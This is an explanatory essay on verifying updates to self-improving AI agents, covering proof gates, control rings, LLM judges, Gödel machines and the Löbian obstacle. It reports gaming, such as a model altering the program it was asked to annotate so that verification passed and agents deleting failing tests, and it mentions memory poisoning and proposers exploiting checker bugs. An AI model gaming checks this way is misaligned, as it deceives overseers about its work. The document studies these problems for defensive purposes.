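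Proofs about code therefore have to concern its behaviour. They usually show that the code meets a contract, which has a precondition that must be true when the program starts and a postcondition that must be true when it finishes. For the refund tool, the precondition could be that the order exists, and the postcondition that the tool never refunds an order more than 30 days old. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input that satisfies the precondition.

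### A guard around every model call

An agent's code also calls language models, and nobody can prove what a large language model will write. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, get around this by wrapping every call in a guard:

1. The guard requests an output from the model and checks it against a contract written for that call.
2. If the output fails, the guard reports which conditions it broke and requests another, up to five in total.
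3. If all five fail, the guard runs a fallback instead. This is a simple program with no model in it, which Dafny has already proved to satisfy the contract.

The guard's output always satisfies the contract, because it has either passed the check or come from the fallback. This is true for any model weights, so an operator can fine-tune the model without having to keep its weights inside a ball or a box. Dafny then uses the contracts of the individual calls to prove that the whole program meets the user's specification.

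One example is a search for a formula that fits noisy data, where part of the answer is known in advance. The result must be at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for x above 1. One candidate was a·x + b, with small neural networks choosing a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny correctly rejected it, because the result is always 0 when a and b are both 0, which violates both bounds.

Another candidate was a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Raising the exponent lowers x^d when x is below 1 and increases it when x is above 1, so x^d is at least x^0.8 in the first case and at least √x in the second. Multiplying by a preserves both bounds because a is at least 1. Every choice of a and d in those ranges is therefore acceptable, so training could search them freely. It produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

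SEVerA uses this verification gate inside a loop. A planning model writes a candidate program, and Dafny either accepts it or sends back the errors. The system adds accepted programs to a pool, trains them if it can, and scores them on example tasks. The failures of the best program then guide the next proposals, for up to ten rounds.

The table compares SEVerA with the same search run without a specification. In the two Dafny tasks, the agent adds the annotations Dafny needs to verify a program and must not change the program itself. In the other two tasks, it serves customers of a shop or an airline and must follow company policy.

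| Task | Success without specification | Success with SEVerA | Violations without specification | Violations with SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 84.8% | 97.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| DafnyBench | 79.2% | 89.1% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Shop | 49.4% | 53.6% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Airline | 44.7% | 52.6% | 25.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The higher success rates are more surprising. Banerjee and colleagues think the specification steers the planner away from shortcuts and towards better programs. They also prove that, under some conditions, satisfying a specification need not reduce performance. If the scoring ranks every compliant output above every violating one, replacing each violation with the fallback's output can only raise the score.

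The airline agent broke no policy, but it failed to resolve almost half of its customers' requests, and in 21.6% of cases the fallback supplied the final output. The proof also rests on several assumptions, including that the user's policy checker, the stated properties of library functions and the translation of the verified program into Python are all correct. If the checker encoded the refund policy wrongly, the agent would always enforce the wrong policy.

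### Changing the proof along with the program

SEVerA uses Dafny to verify each new program. An earlier approach edits an existing proof to match the changed program. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) applies this approach to controllers for physical systems such as cars. Each model combines a control program with differential equations for the system's motion. A "verification-preserving model update" changes the equations, the control program and the proof together. One such update adds noise to the equations, makes the controller keep larger safety distances, and adjusts the proof to match.

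Nobody knows in advance which model is accurate, so the operator uses such updates to prepare a set of models, each with its own proof. The controller takes only actions that are safe under every model in the set, and it discards any model that its observations contradict.

Suppose a car's brakes slow it by 4, 6 or 8 metres per second every second, but it isn't known which. A car travelling at speed v with braking strength B needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, that is 50, about 33 or 25 metres. The car keeps a distance of 50 metres until the weakest braking strength is ruled out, and can then reduce the distance to about 33 metres.

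The safety proof assumes that one model in the set is accurate. Observations never contradict that model, so it always stays in the set, and every action the controller takes is safe under that model. In a simulation of cruise control with an unknown error in the acceleration, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method.

But if the brakes' real strength were 3, all three proofs would still be valid and the car could crash. The improvement is also limited, because a finite set of models can shrink only a finite number of times.

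### A small core that stays the same

A large agent has too many parts to verify as a whole, but an operator can verify the part that every action must pass through. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, does this for Antahkarana, an open software platform for running agents. A component called the control ring reviews each action the agent proposes, and issues a token if it allows the action. Soni checks three properties of this mechanism:

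- No tool acts without a valid token for that specific action.
- Once a supervisor pauses or stops an agent, the agent takes no action in any later time step.
- No token works twice.

Soni reduced the mechanism to a small model with 291 reachable states, and a program checked all of them. A faulty checker might approve everything, so Soni also ran it on three deliberately broken models. It found a violation in each and gave the shortest sequence leading to it, which was between four and eight steps long. To keep the model consistent with the real software, the developer replays recorded runs through it, and the automated tests fail if the model can't reproduce a run.

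Every new capability must pass tests written before it was built, as well as all earlier tests. Soni followed the platform through six more releases, as the number of tests grew from 122 to 563, and reports that the core properties held unchanged. Soni acknowledges that these repeated checks don't prove future releases will preserve those properties. Soni also lists six standing invariants, but describes exhaustive results for only the three above.

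One release added a similar check for memory, using a model with 273 states. When the agent forgets a fact, it must also delete every record derived from that fact. This addresses a weakness exploited by the SkillJack attack, in which harmful skills kept working after the poisoned records they came from were deleted. The check would work only if the system had correctly recorded where each skill came from.

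The platform can propose changes to its own safety policy. It can adopt a stricter rule by itself once the tests pass, but a human has to approve a looser one. In one demonstration, it lowered the risk score that triggers a notification from 0.80 to 0.59. The approval requirement keeps unattended changes cautious, but a system that can only tighten its rules will eventually block useful work, and a person will then have to approve a looser rule.

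A later release lets the system change more than its policy. The new gate accepts a change only if it brings a verified gain, passes adversarial tests, and can be undone in one step. In one run, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a change that only made the model more confident. Soni checked the gate's logic for all 72 combinations of inputs. This shows that the gate applies its rule correctly, but a statistical test is still needed to determine whether a measured gain is real.

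The most important gap is that the control ring's decisions depend on a learned risk score, which Soni leaves out of the formal model. If a harmful action gets a low score, the ring issues a token and the tool acts, yet all three properties still hold. Soni's tests are encouraging, though separate from the proof: none of 432 attempts to plant malicious instructions led to a real action.

### Two updates that look the same to the gate

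Learned judges can fill part of this gap, but only if they are given enough evidence. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small simulated world, where an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates to the agent's program all earned a reward of 50 in five steps, but two of them displaced the sushi. A gate given only the reward and the number of steps must treat all four alike, whatever threshold it uses. This is an extreme case of the overlap in Scrivens's impossibility result, and a gate can avoid it by using more information than those two numbers.

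DoppelVet gets the extra information by comparing the candidate with a rival:

1. It searches for another update that gets exactly the same results on the gate's existing measures but behaves as differently as possible. The search doesn't use any safety labels.
2. It runs both updates from the same starting state and shows both records to a language model, which judges whether the candidate is riskier. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averages the two scores.
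3. It adopts the candidate only if the risk score is low enough and the candidate passes a set of fixed checks. If there is no suitable rival, it keeps the incumbent.

Duan and colleagues tested nine language models as judges in the simulated worlds and on customer-service conversations. They measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen harmful update as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

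| Judge | Worlds, candidate alone | Worlds, with rival | Service, candidate alone | Service, with rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.939 | 0.570 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.651 | 0.970 | 0.694 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.621 | 0.855 | 0.616 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.569 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.493 | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| GPT-4o | 0.780 | 0.922 | 0.599 | 0.816 |
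| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.758 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |

Every judge did better when it could compare the candidate with a rival. The two strongest judges barely improved in the simulated worlds, because they could already detect the harm from the candidate's record alone. They improved more on the conversations, which are harder to judge.

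In the conversation tests, the rival was the same agent without the new memory, so the tests came close to comparing the agent with the incumbent. But the researchers used only rivals that had behaved safely, and an operator wouldn't always know whether a rival had.

The researchers also let 464 programs in the simulated worlds update themselves ten times, with each accepted candidate replacing the incumbent. They turned off monitoring and rollback, so the gate was the only protection. A program counted as "degraded" if its safety score fell below its starting value.

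| Gate | Adopted a harmful update | Degraded at some point | Degraded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and length only | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| One judge, candidate alone | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Four judges, candidate alone | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

With DoppelVet, 2 programs degraded at some point, down from 141. It still kept about 90% of the safe updates it was offered.

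The gate still makes mistakes. On a separate set of test cases in the same worlds, with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, it accepted 226 of 260 safe updates (87%) and 10 of 186 harmful ones (5.4%). The ratio of true to false acceptance rates was about 16. The best trained classifier on Scrivens's four simulated machines had a ratio of 1.6, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. If the errors were independent, the chance of accepting at least one harmful update would pass 50% after 13 harmful proposals.

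The benefit was much smaller when the agent used the memories DoppelVet chose in new customer-service conversations. The agent broke policy in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 when the original gate chose the memories. In 24 cases one of the two memories was safer than the other, and DoppelVet chose the safer one 16 times. Flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Choosing between two memories also doesn't show that either is safe, since DoppelVet may keep the less harmful of two harmful ones.

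### What a proof costs in 2026

Proofs would be a more practical alternative to judges if they were easy to produce, and proofs of simple properties have been for some time. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes automatic solvers that run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's S3 storage service. These solvers handle only statements in a simple logical language. Proof assistants such as Lean can express far more, but they are notoriously difficult for people to use.

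AI agents can now do much of that work. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents generated about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician had a five-year grant for the same task.

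The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of how the theorems depended on one another. Human researchers occasionally suggested priorities, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says the only mathematics humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

Checking ordinary software can take far less effort. In the SEVerA experiments, the agent took an average of 18 seconds per program on HumanEvalDafny and 26 on DafnyBench. Those programs came with specifications, so the agent only had to help Dafny find the proofs.

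Proofs that take less computation make a verification gate more useful without making it less sound. The gate may reject a candidate only because the verifier ran out of time before finding a proof. A better prover would find more of the proofs that exist, which would raise the true acceptance rate. Some safe programs will still have no proof at all. The operator can also require the proposer to supply a proof with each candidate, so that the gate only has to check it.

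But the checker must be reliable. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. A proposer that keeps searching for whatever the checker accepts would be well placed to find such bugs. Anthropic also used two independent checkers on its own proof.

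### What the specification leaves out

Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its agents had proved the right statement by comparing theirs with the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Gates have no such reference definition of "harmless" to check an agent's changes against.

Mistakes in a statement also matter more for a safety gate than for a mathematical proof. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem sometimes wrote false intermediate statements, and other agents caught several of them early. A false statement they missed would have wasted time, but a sound checker would never have accepted a proof of it. If a safety specification omits an important requirement, however, a harmful change can have a valid proof, and the gate will then adopt the change.

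An agent can pass verification by changing the program it was asked to annotate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated the HumanEvalDafny programs without SEVerA, 76.8% of its results passed verification, but only 73.7% both passed and left the original program unchanged. In the other 3.1%, the proof was valid but applied to a different program from the user's. Banerjee and colleagues prevent this by requiring the program to stay the same apart from the annotations. They also cite coding agents that deleted failing tests instead of fixing the bugs. Adding a rule against each trick blocks only those that somebody has noticed.

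Chen and colleagues point out that passing a gate shows only that an update complies with the controls in place at that step, and those controls may omit some of what users need. These omissions can accumulate if the agent repeatedly keeps updates because they score well.

Proofs and learned judges fail differently under this kind of selection. Suppose an airline's agent keeps rewriting its refund tool to resolve more requests. The specification requires the agent to check the customer's identity and to keep the refund within the fare, but neither rule restricts where the money goes. Some rewritten versions resolve more requests by sending refunds to any card number given in the chat, which would let a thief with a customer's personal details collect the money.

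Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful candidates break one of the two rules and the other 100 use only the card loophole. A sound verifier rejects all 900 and accepts all 100. A learned judge that misses 5% of each group accepts 45 from the first and 5 from the second.

Suppose the proposer produces more of whatever was accepted before. With the verifier, the proposer moves towards the loophole, and the share of harmful candidates accepted rises from 10% towards 100%, but none of the accepted candidates skips the identity check or refunds too much. With the judge, the proposer moves towards whatever the judge tends to miss, perhaps candidates with reassuring comments in their records. The judge's error rate also rises, and the harmful changes it accepts can break either rule.

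The verifier's false acceptance rate, measured by actual harm instead of by the specification, therefore starts at 10% in this example and rises.

The two failures also need different repairs. Once someone notices the loophole, the operator can add a rule that refunds must go to the original payment card, and the verifier will enforce it on every later candidate. Training the judge on examples of the loophole would help it spot similar cases but wouldn't guarantee that it catches them. The judge is more likely than the verifier to reveal the loophole, though, because it can see where the money went. A comparison like DoppelVet's could make the loophole more obvious by showing the judge a rival that resolved the same requests but refunded the original card.

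An operator can require approval from both the verifier and the judge. In this example, only the 5 loophole candidates that the judge missed would get through at first. The proposer could learn to get more loophole candidates past the judge, but the verifier would still stop every candidate that broke a written rule.

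## What happens when an update changes the verifier itself?

If an update changes the verifier, the new verifier will check every later update. A system can safely replace its verifier with a faster one if it proves that the new one accepts nothing the old one would reject. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents a system from proving in general that whatever its own verifier accepts is safe. Practical designs therefore keep the verifier outside the part of the system that updates can change.

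Some papers published in 2026 argue that formal verification can't cover systems that keep changing or become complex enough, but their theorems at most rule out a gate that decides every case correctly. A sound gate that rejects any update it can't verify is still possible, though nobody knows how many good updates it would reject.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is the classic design for a system that may rewrite its own verifier. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how it works:

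1. The machine starts with a program that has two parts, a problem solver that acts in the world and a proof searcher.
2. The program also contains axioms. These describe the hardware, the program itself, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is the score the machine should maximise over the rest of its life.
3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove a "target theorem" about each one. The theorem is that making this rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is and continuing to search.
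4. As soon as the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite. It may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 3 includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected utility from 100 to 110, but expected utility would be 120 if the machine kept searching. The rewrite is an improvement, but the target theorem is false, so the machine should keep searching.

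This is the basis of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The result is relative to the utility function, axioms and searcher that the designers chose. If the axioms are consistent but describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

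The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short proof-generating programs first and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. With 20 possible instructions, a program of 10 instructions gets about one ten-trillionth of the time. If that program needs one second to produce its proof, the machine would take roughly 325,000 years to find the proof. A better searcher could be much faster, but the machine would first have to use the original searcher to prove that.

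### Benchmarks instead of proofs

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), building such a machine wasn't feasible until language-model agents became powerful enough. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) then replaced the proofs with tests. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, and benchmarks measure how well the new versions perform. The system keeps an archive of agents and chooses some as parents for further changes, so a version that isn't currently the best can still have descendants.

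The agents can't change the process that maintains the archive and chooses the parents. Two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also allow changes to the procedure for making modifications.

A benchmark score leaves out much of what the target theorem covers. One agent might solve 50% of the test tasks but write poor self-modifications, while another solves 45% and writes much better ones. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports this kind of mismatch between agents' coding scores and their potential for self-improvement. The original Gödel machine would take this potential into account, because its utility function covers the machine's whole future.

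### Why a system can't vouch for its own logic

Proofs have a different problem when an agent has to judge a successor that will also rely on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves.

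*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains the obstacle with a simple agent. An untrusted component suggests an action, together with a proof that the action is safe, meaning at least as good as a fallback such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback. The proofs use a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

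Now suppose the suggested action is to create a successor that has a better suggester but uses the same theory and the same checker. The incumbent could try to justify this as follows:

1. The successor will act only if T proves the action safe, or if the action is the fallback.
2. Whatever T proves safe is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The incumbent can prove the first step by examining the successor's code. The second step is difficult because the incumbent would have to prove it within T.

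An agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this point in *Vingean Reflection*, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T also proves S. So if T could prove step 2 for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the most harmful one. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true":

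1. Add "S is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the result T*.
2. Since S is false in T*, the assumption lets T* prove that T doesn't prove S.
3. If T doesn't prove S, then adding "S is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* must be inconsistent.
5. Adding "S is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves S.

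Despite the obstacle, the incumbent can still use any particular proof. If it receives a valid proof in T that opening a certain valve is safe, it can conclude that opening the valve is safe. But it can't conclude beforehand that every proof its successor will ever find has a true conclusion.

Fallenstein and Soares show that Gödel machines also face this obstacle, because a Gödel machine needs step 2 to rewrite itself as another Gödel machine with the same theory. The machine also can't prove that rewriting is strictly better than not rewriting, because it can't prove that its present theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the machine can't rule out that not rewriting would lead it, through a faulty proof, to the best possible action.

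Some rewrites avoid both problems. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the greatest possible reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Switching to a program that only presses the lever is provably better, because any delay loses reward, whatever the machine might prove later. The new program also doesn't rely on proofs.

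### The procrastination paradox

Adding step 2 as an axiom causes a problem, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with an agent whose only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. At each moment the agent can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation a moment later.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed. Since it trusts that version's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

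An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the mistake of waiting, though it also blocks good rewrites. A solution has to allow those rewrites without allowing the mistake.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest method uses a series of theories. The first, T₀, is ZFC, and each later theory is the previous one plus the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom that everything T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅.

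This agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀, where the argument no longer works. Starting from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ would allow a million rewrites, which is still finite. Each successor also has a weaker theory than the one before. For example, T₇ can prove that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ can't prove its own consistency. The designers need to believe that the stronger theories are consistent, which requires assumptions beyond the consistency of ZFC.

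Fallenstein later found an infinite series of theories in which each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true, for a limited class of statements. The class consists of claims that a condition holds at every time step, where a computer can check the condition at any given step. "The robot never enters an obstacle" can take this form. An agent that uses these theories can justify rewrites indefinitely.

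The restriction excludes statements that something will happen eventually, such as "the button will be pressed". A designer could set a deadline instead, since a computer can check whether the button has been pressed within 100 steps. The restriction may matter little for safety requirements, because many of them say that something must never happen. Fallenstein and Soares also outline how to extend the method to an agent that maximises reward, if later rewards count for less.

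*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that another infinite series of theories, known as Marcello's Waterfall, runs into the procrastination paradox. Paul Christiano and colleagues tried replacing proofs with probabilities, but Fallenstein and Soares note that the paradox returned in almost the same form.

Another option is to trust a successor only within limits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts approximate trust over a bounded horizon, and concludes that the logical obstacles restrict self-improvement without making it impossible. Proof length is an example of where a limit can help. For any particular statement S, T can prove "if S has a proof of at most 1,000 characters, then S is true". If such a proof exists, T proves S. If not, T can establish that by checking every possible text up to that length. But a successor approved this way can't rely on longer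 proofs, and justifying a higher limit generally takes a longer argument.

All these methods apply to agents that act on formal proofs. In its summary, MIRI acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but presents formal proof as the best available model of how an agent could reason abstractly about a smarter successor.

### A verifier that updates can't change

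A fixed verifier avoids the Löbian obstacle because it only checks each update's proof and never has to prove that its own future verdicts will be right. Its designers have to trust its theory and its code, just as mathematicians rely on ZFC without a proof in ZFC that it is consistent.

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which uses tests instead of proofs, has the same kind of boundary. Wu and colleagues' protected layer includes the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and the record of the error budget. Candidates may change the model, the training procedure or the code that does the tasks, but they can't rewrite or bypass this layer.

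An operator who wants to change the protected layer needs a separate argument that the new version is valid, because passing a test under the old rules doesn't authorise the change. The operator also has to keep a single error budget across all versions of the evaluator. If each new evaluator got a fresh 5% allowance, the chance of at least one false acceptance across ten evaluators could reach 50%.

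Keeping the checker fixed still leaves room for self-improvement, because finding a proof is separate from checking it. The system can freely rewrite its prover, the part that finds proofs. After a bad rewrite, it may find fewer valid proofs, but a sound checker still won't accept an invalid one. A much better prover could therefore get many more updates through the same checker.

However, the system can't adopt new axioms, so it can never use an update whose safety only a stronger theory can prove. It also can't correct its own specification, so a person has to close gaps like the loophole in the airline's refund tool. Improvements to the checker, such as making it faster, have to come from outside the system.

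An operator could relax the last restriction by letting the system replace its checker if it proves that the new one accepts only statements that the original theory T proves. This proof compares the new checker with T and doesn't have to show that T is right, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it. The system could replace a checker that takes ten minutes with one that takes a minute, and later replace that one too. After any number of replacements, the checker would still accept only statements that T proves. The designers' trust in T would therefore cover the whole series, but the system still couldn't move to a stronger theory.

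Testing a new verifier on examples would give weaker assurance than such a proof, because a proposer could search for the rare unsafe candidates that the verifier accepts.

### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) is about properties that depend only on what a program does. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

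For example, suppose a gate could always determine whether a program will delete the user's files. For any program M, we could write a candidate that runs M in isolation, then deletes the files if M finishes. The candidate is unsafe exactly when M finishes, so the gate could determine whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

A sound gate can reject this candidate if it finds no proof of safety within a time limit. But even with unlimited time, it will also have to reject some safe candidates, because not all of them have proofs. If they did, an operator could run a candidate in isolation while searching for a proof. Eventually either the candidate would try to delete the files or the search would find a proof, so the operator could decide every case, which is impossible.

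Schmidhuber considers the theorem irrelevant to most practical problems because it concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Limiting the inputs and the running time makes every case decidable in principle, but checking them all may take too long.

Moser and colleagues constructed a candidate that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate predicts. They also rule out two apparent ways to avoid this problem. One is to require only that the gate find some improvement whenever the proposer offers one. The proposer can defeat this by offering a single new candidate that performs badly if the gate picks it and well if the gate doesn't.

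The other is to let the gate make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time. This doesn't work for a gate that always stops, because simulating every possible sequence of random choices and taking the majority verdict would give a gate that is never wrong, which is impossible. This argument doesn't apply to SGM, because SGM limits only false acceptances and may miss any number of improvements.

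Moser and colleagues' third result applies even to gates that work correctly. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises a score based on limited evaluation but lowers the true score. Suppose an evaluation covers only an agent's first hour of work, and each update gains one point in that hour but loses two points later. After 20 updates, the measured score would be 20 points higher and the total score 20 points lower, even if the gate had a valid proof of every measured gain.

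### Does safety certification require a system to stop changing?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, which it treats as a fixed rule that turns each program into the next one. It proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step preserves its safety status. The proof requires that the rule turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also requires that a program that never produces output count as unsafe, and that the rule leave it unsafe.

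The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the paper's much stronger conclusion that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. The theorem counts an unsafe program that stays unsafe as preserving its status, so part of the difficulty is finding out whether the program is safe now. The paper's conclusion is about programs already known to be safe, where that difficulty doesn't arise.

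The paper's own example contradicts the conclusion. In that example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule removes the answers for every input except 0. A safe program is therefore never safe after the next step, so a one-line algorithm that always answers "no" correctly decides whether a safe program will stay safe.

A system can also keep changing forever while every version stays safe. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with an even number. Under the update rule, each new version first runs the old version on the input 0. If the result is 0, the new version answers 1. Otherwise it takes the old version's answer to the actual input and adds 2. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. If the first version always answers 2, the second always answers 4, the third always answers 6, and so on. These answers are all even, so it's easy to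 prove that every version is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AI systems can't solve the problem, because each supervisor would need its own supervisor. The proof assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself. A fixed checker ends this regress, and it can be much simpler than the system that writes the proofs.

The paper has a stronger result about testing. If a verifier accepts every program that behaves correctly on a finite set of inputs, infinitely many unsafe programs will pass, because they can misbehave on inputs outside the set. But a proof can cover all of a program's inputs by using its code.

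A sound verification gate rejects some safe programs, but that is no reason to distrust its acceptances. Gumbau Mezquita dismisses verifiers that reject some programs despite flawless behaviour on the observed inputs, arguing that they either accept nothing or reject some safe programs. Later in the paper, Gumbau Mezquita recognises this tradeoff when discussing systems that must attach a safety proof before acting, which may have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

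### Does complexity make safety unprovable?

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour once that behaviour becomes complex enough. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million random digits almost certainly have a much higher complexity than one digit repeated a million times.

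Each text in Hasan's proof records one input to an AI system, its output, and the policy that the output should follow. The theorem is that, for any sound theory and any large enough n, the theory can't prove the combined statement "this text complies with the policy and its complexity is above n". The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the theory proves such a statement for n = 1,000,000.
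2. Write a program that goes through all the theory's proofs until it finds one of these statements, then prints the text.
3. The program needs a fixed part, say 10,000 bits long, and about 20 more bits to specify the number 1,000,000.
4. A program of roughly 10,020 bits therefore produces a text whose complexity is supposedly above 1,000,000, which is a contradiction.

The argument uses only the second half of the statement, the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that such claims are unprovable above some limit. The first half, that the text complies with the policy, may still be easy to prove.

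For example, suppose the policy requires the last bit of the text to be 0. Half of all texts comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant texts are common. Some of them have enormous complexity, but a verifier can certify any of them by checking one bit. The claim that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant texts is therefore false for this policy. A gate needs to prove that an update is safe, but it doesn't need to prove that the update is complex.

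Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which fits well with a verification gate. But the theorem is about single outputs, and proving an update safe usually means covering every situation in its operating domain.

### How many good updates would a sound gate reject?

None of these theorems gives the share of safe updates that a sound gate would reject, which depends partly on how the proposer writes the updates. For example, it may be hard to prove that a loop will stop if it runs until an answer looks good enough. Adding a limit of 1,000 rounds makes the proof easy, although the program may occasionally stop before it finds an answer. A proposer that learns to write updates this way could get more of them accepted without any change to the gate.

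The share of rejections could rise as a system grows, because a larger system has more interactions for a proof to cover. Gumbau Mezquita points out that even for a fixed, finite system, checking some specifications is so hard in the worst case that no efficient method is likely to exist. Certified regions also tend to shrink as neural networks get larger. But provers are getting better, and if a program has separate parts with clear contracts, an update to one part may need a new proof only for that part.

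Whether the gate can support endless improvement depends on which of these effects is stronger. Suppose every proposal is safe, and the gate can prove half of them safe at the first step. The table shows the expected number of acceptances if that share stays the same or falls as the system changes.

| Share proved safe at step n | Accepted in 1,000 steps | Accepted in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
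| 0.5 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 0.5/n | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.5/n² | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the expected number stays below 1 however long the run continues. The gate would accept nothing unsafe, but it would fail Scrivens's condition of unbounded utility, just as a classifier does when its error rate falls too quickly. Scrivens's proof for verification gates avoids this by keeping every candidate close to one verified controller, so the chance of acceptance stays constant.

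The share of safe updates that a verifier can prove safe may change as a system improves itself, but nobody seems to have measured this. A researcher could use a resource-intensive oracle to identify safe updates at several stages of a run, then count how many the verifier can prove safe within a fixed time. The experiment would need to include both a proposer that doesn't use the verifier's feedback and one that learns to write provable updates, since the second might keep the share high by avoiding useful changes that are hard to prove safe.
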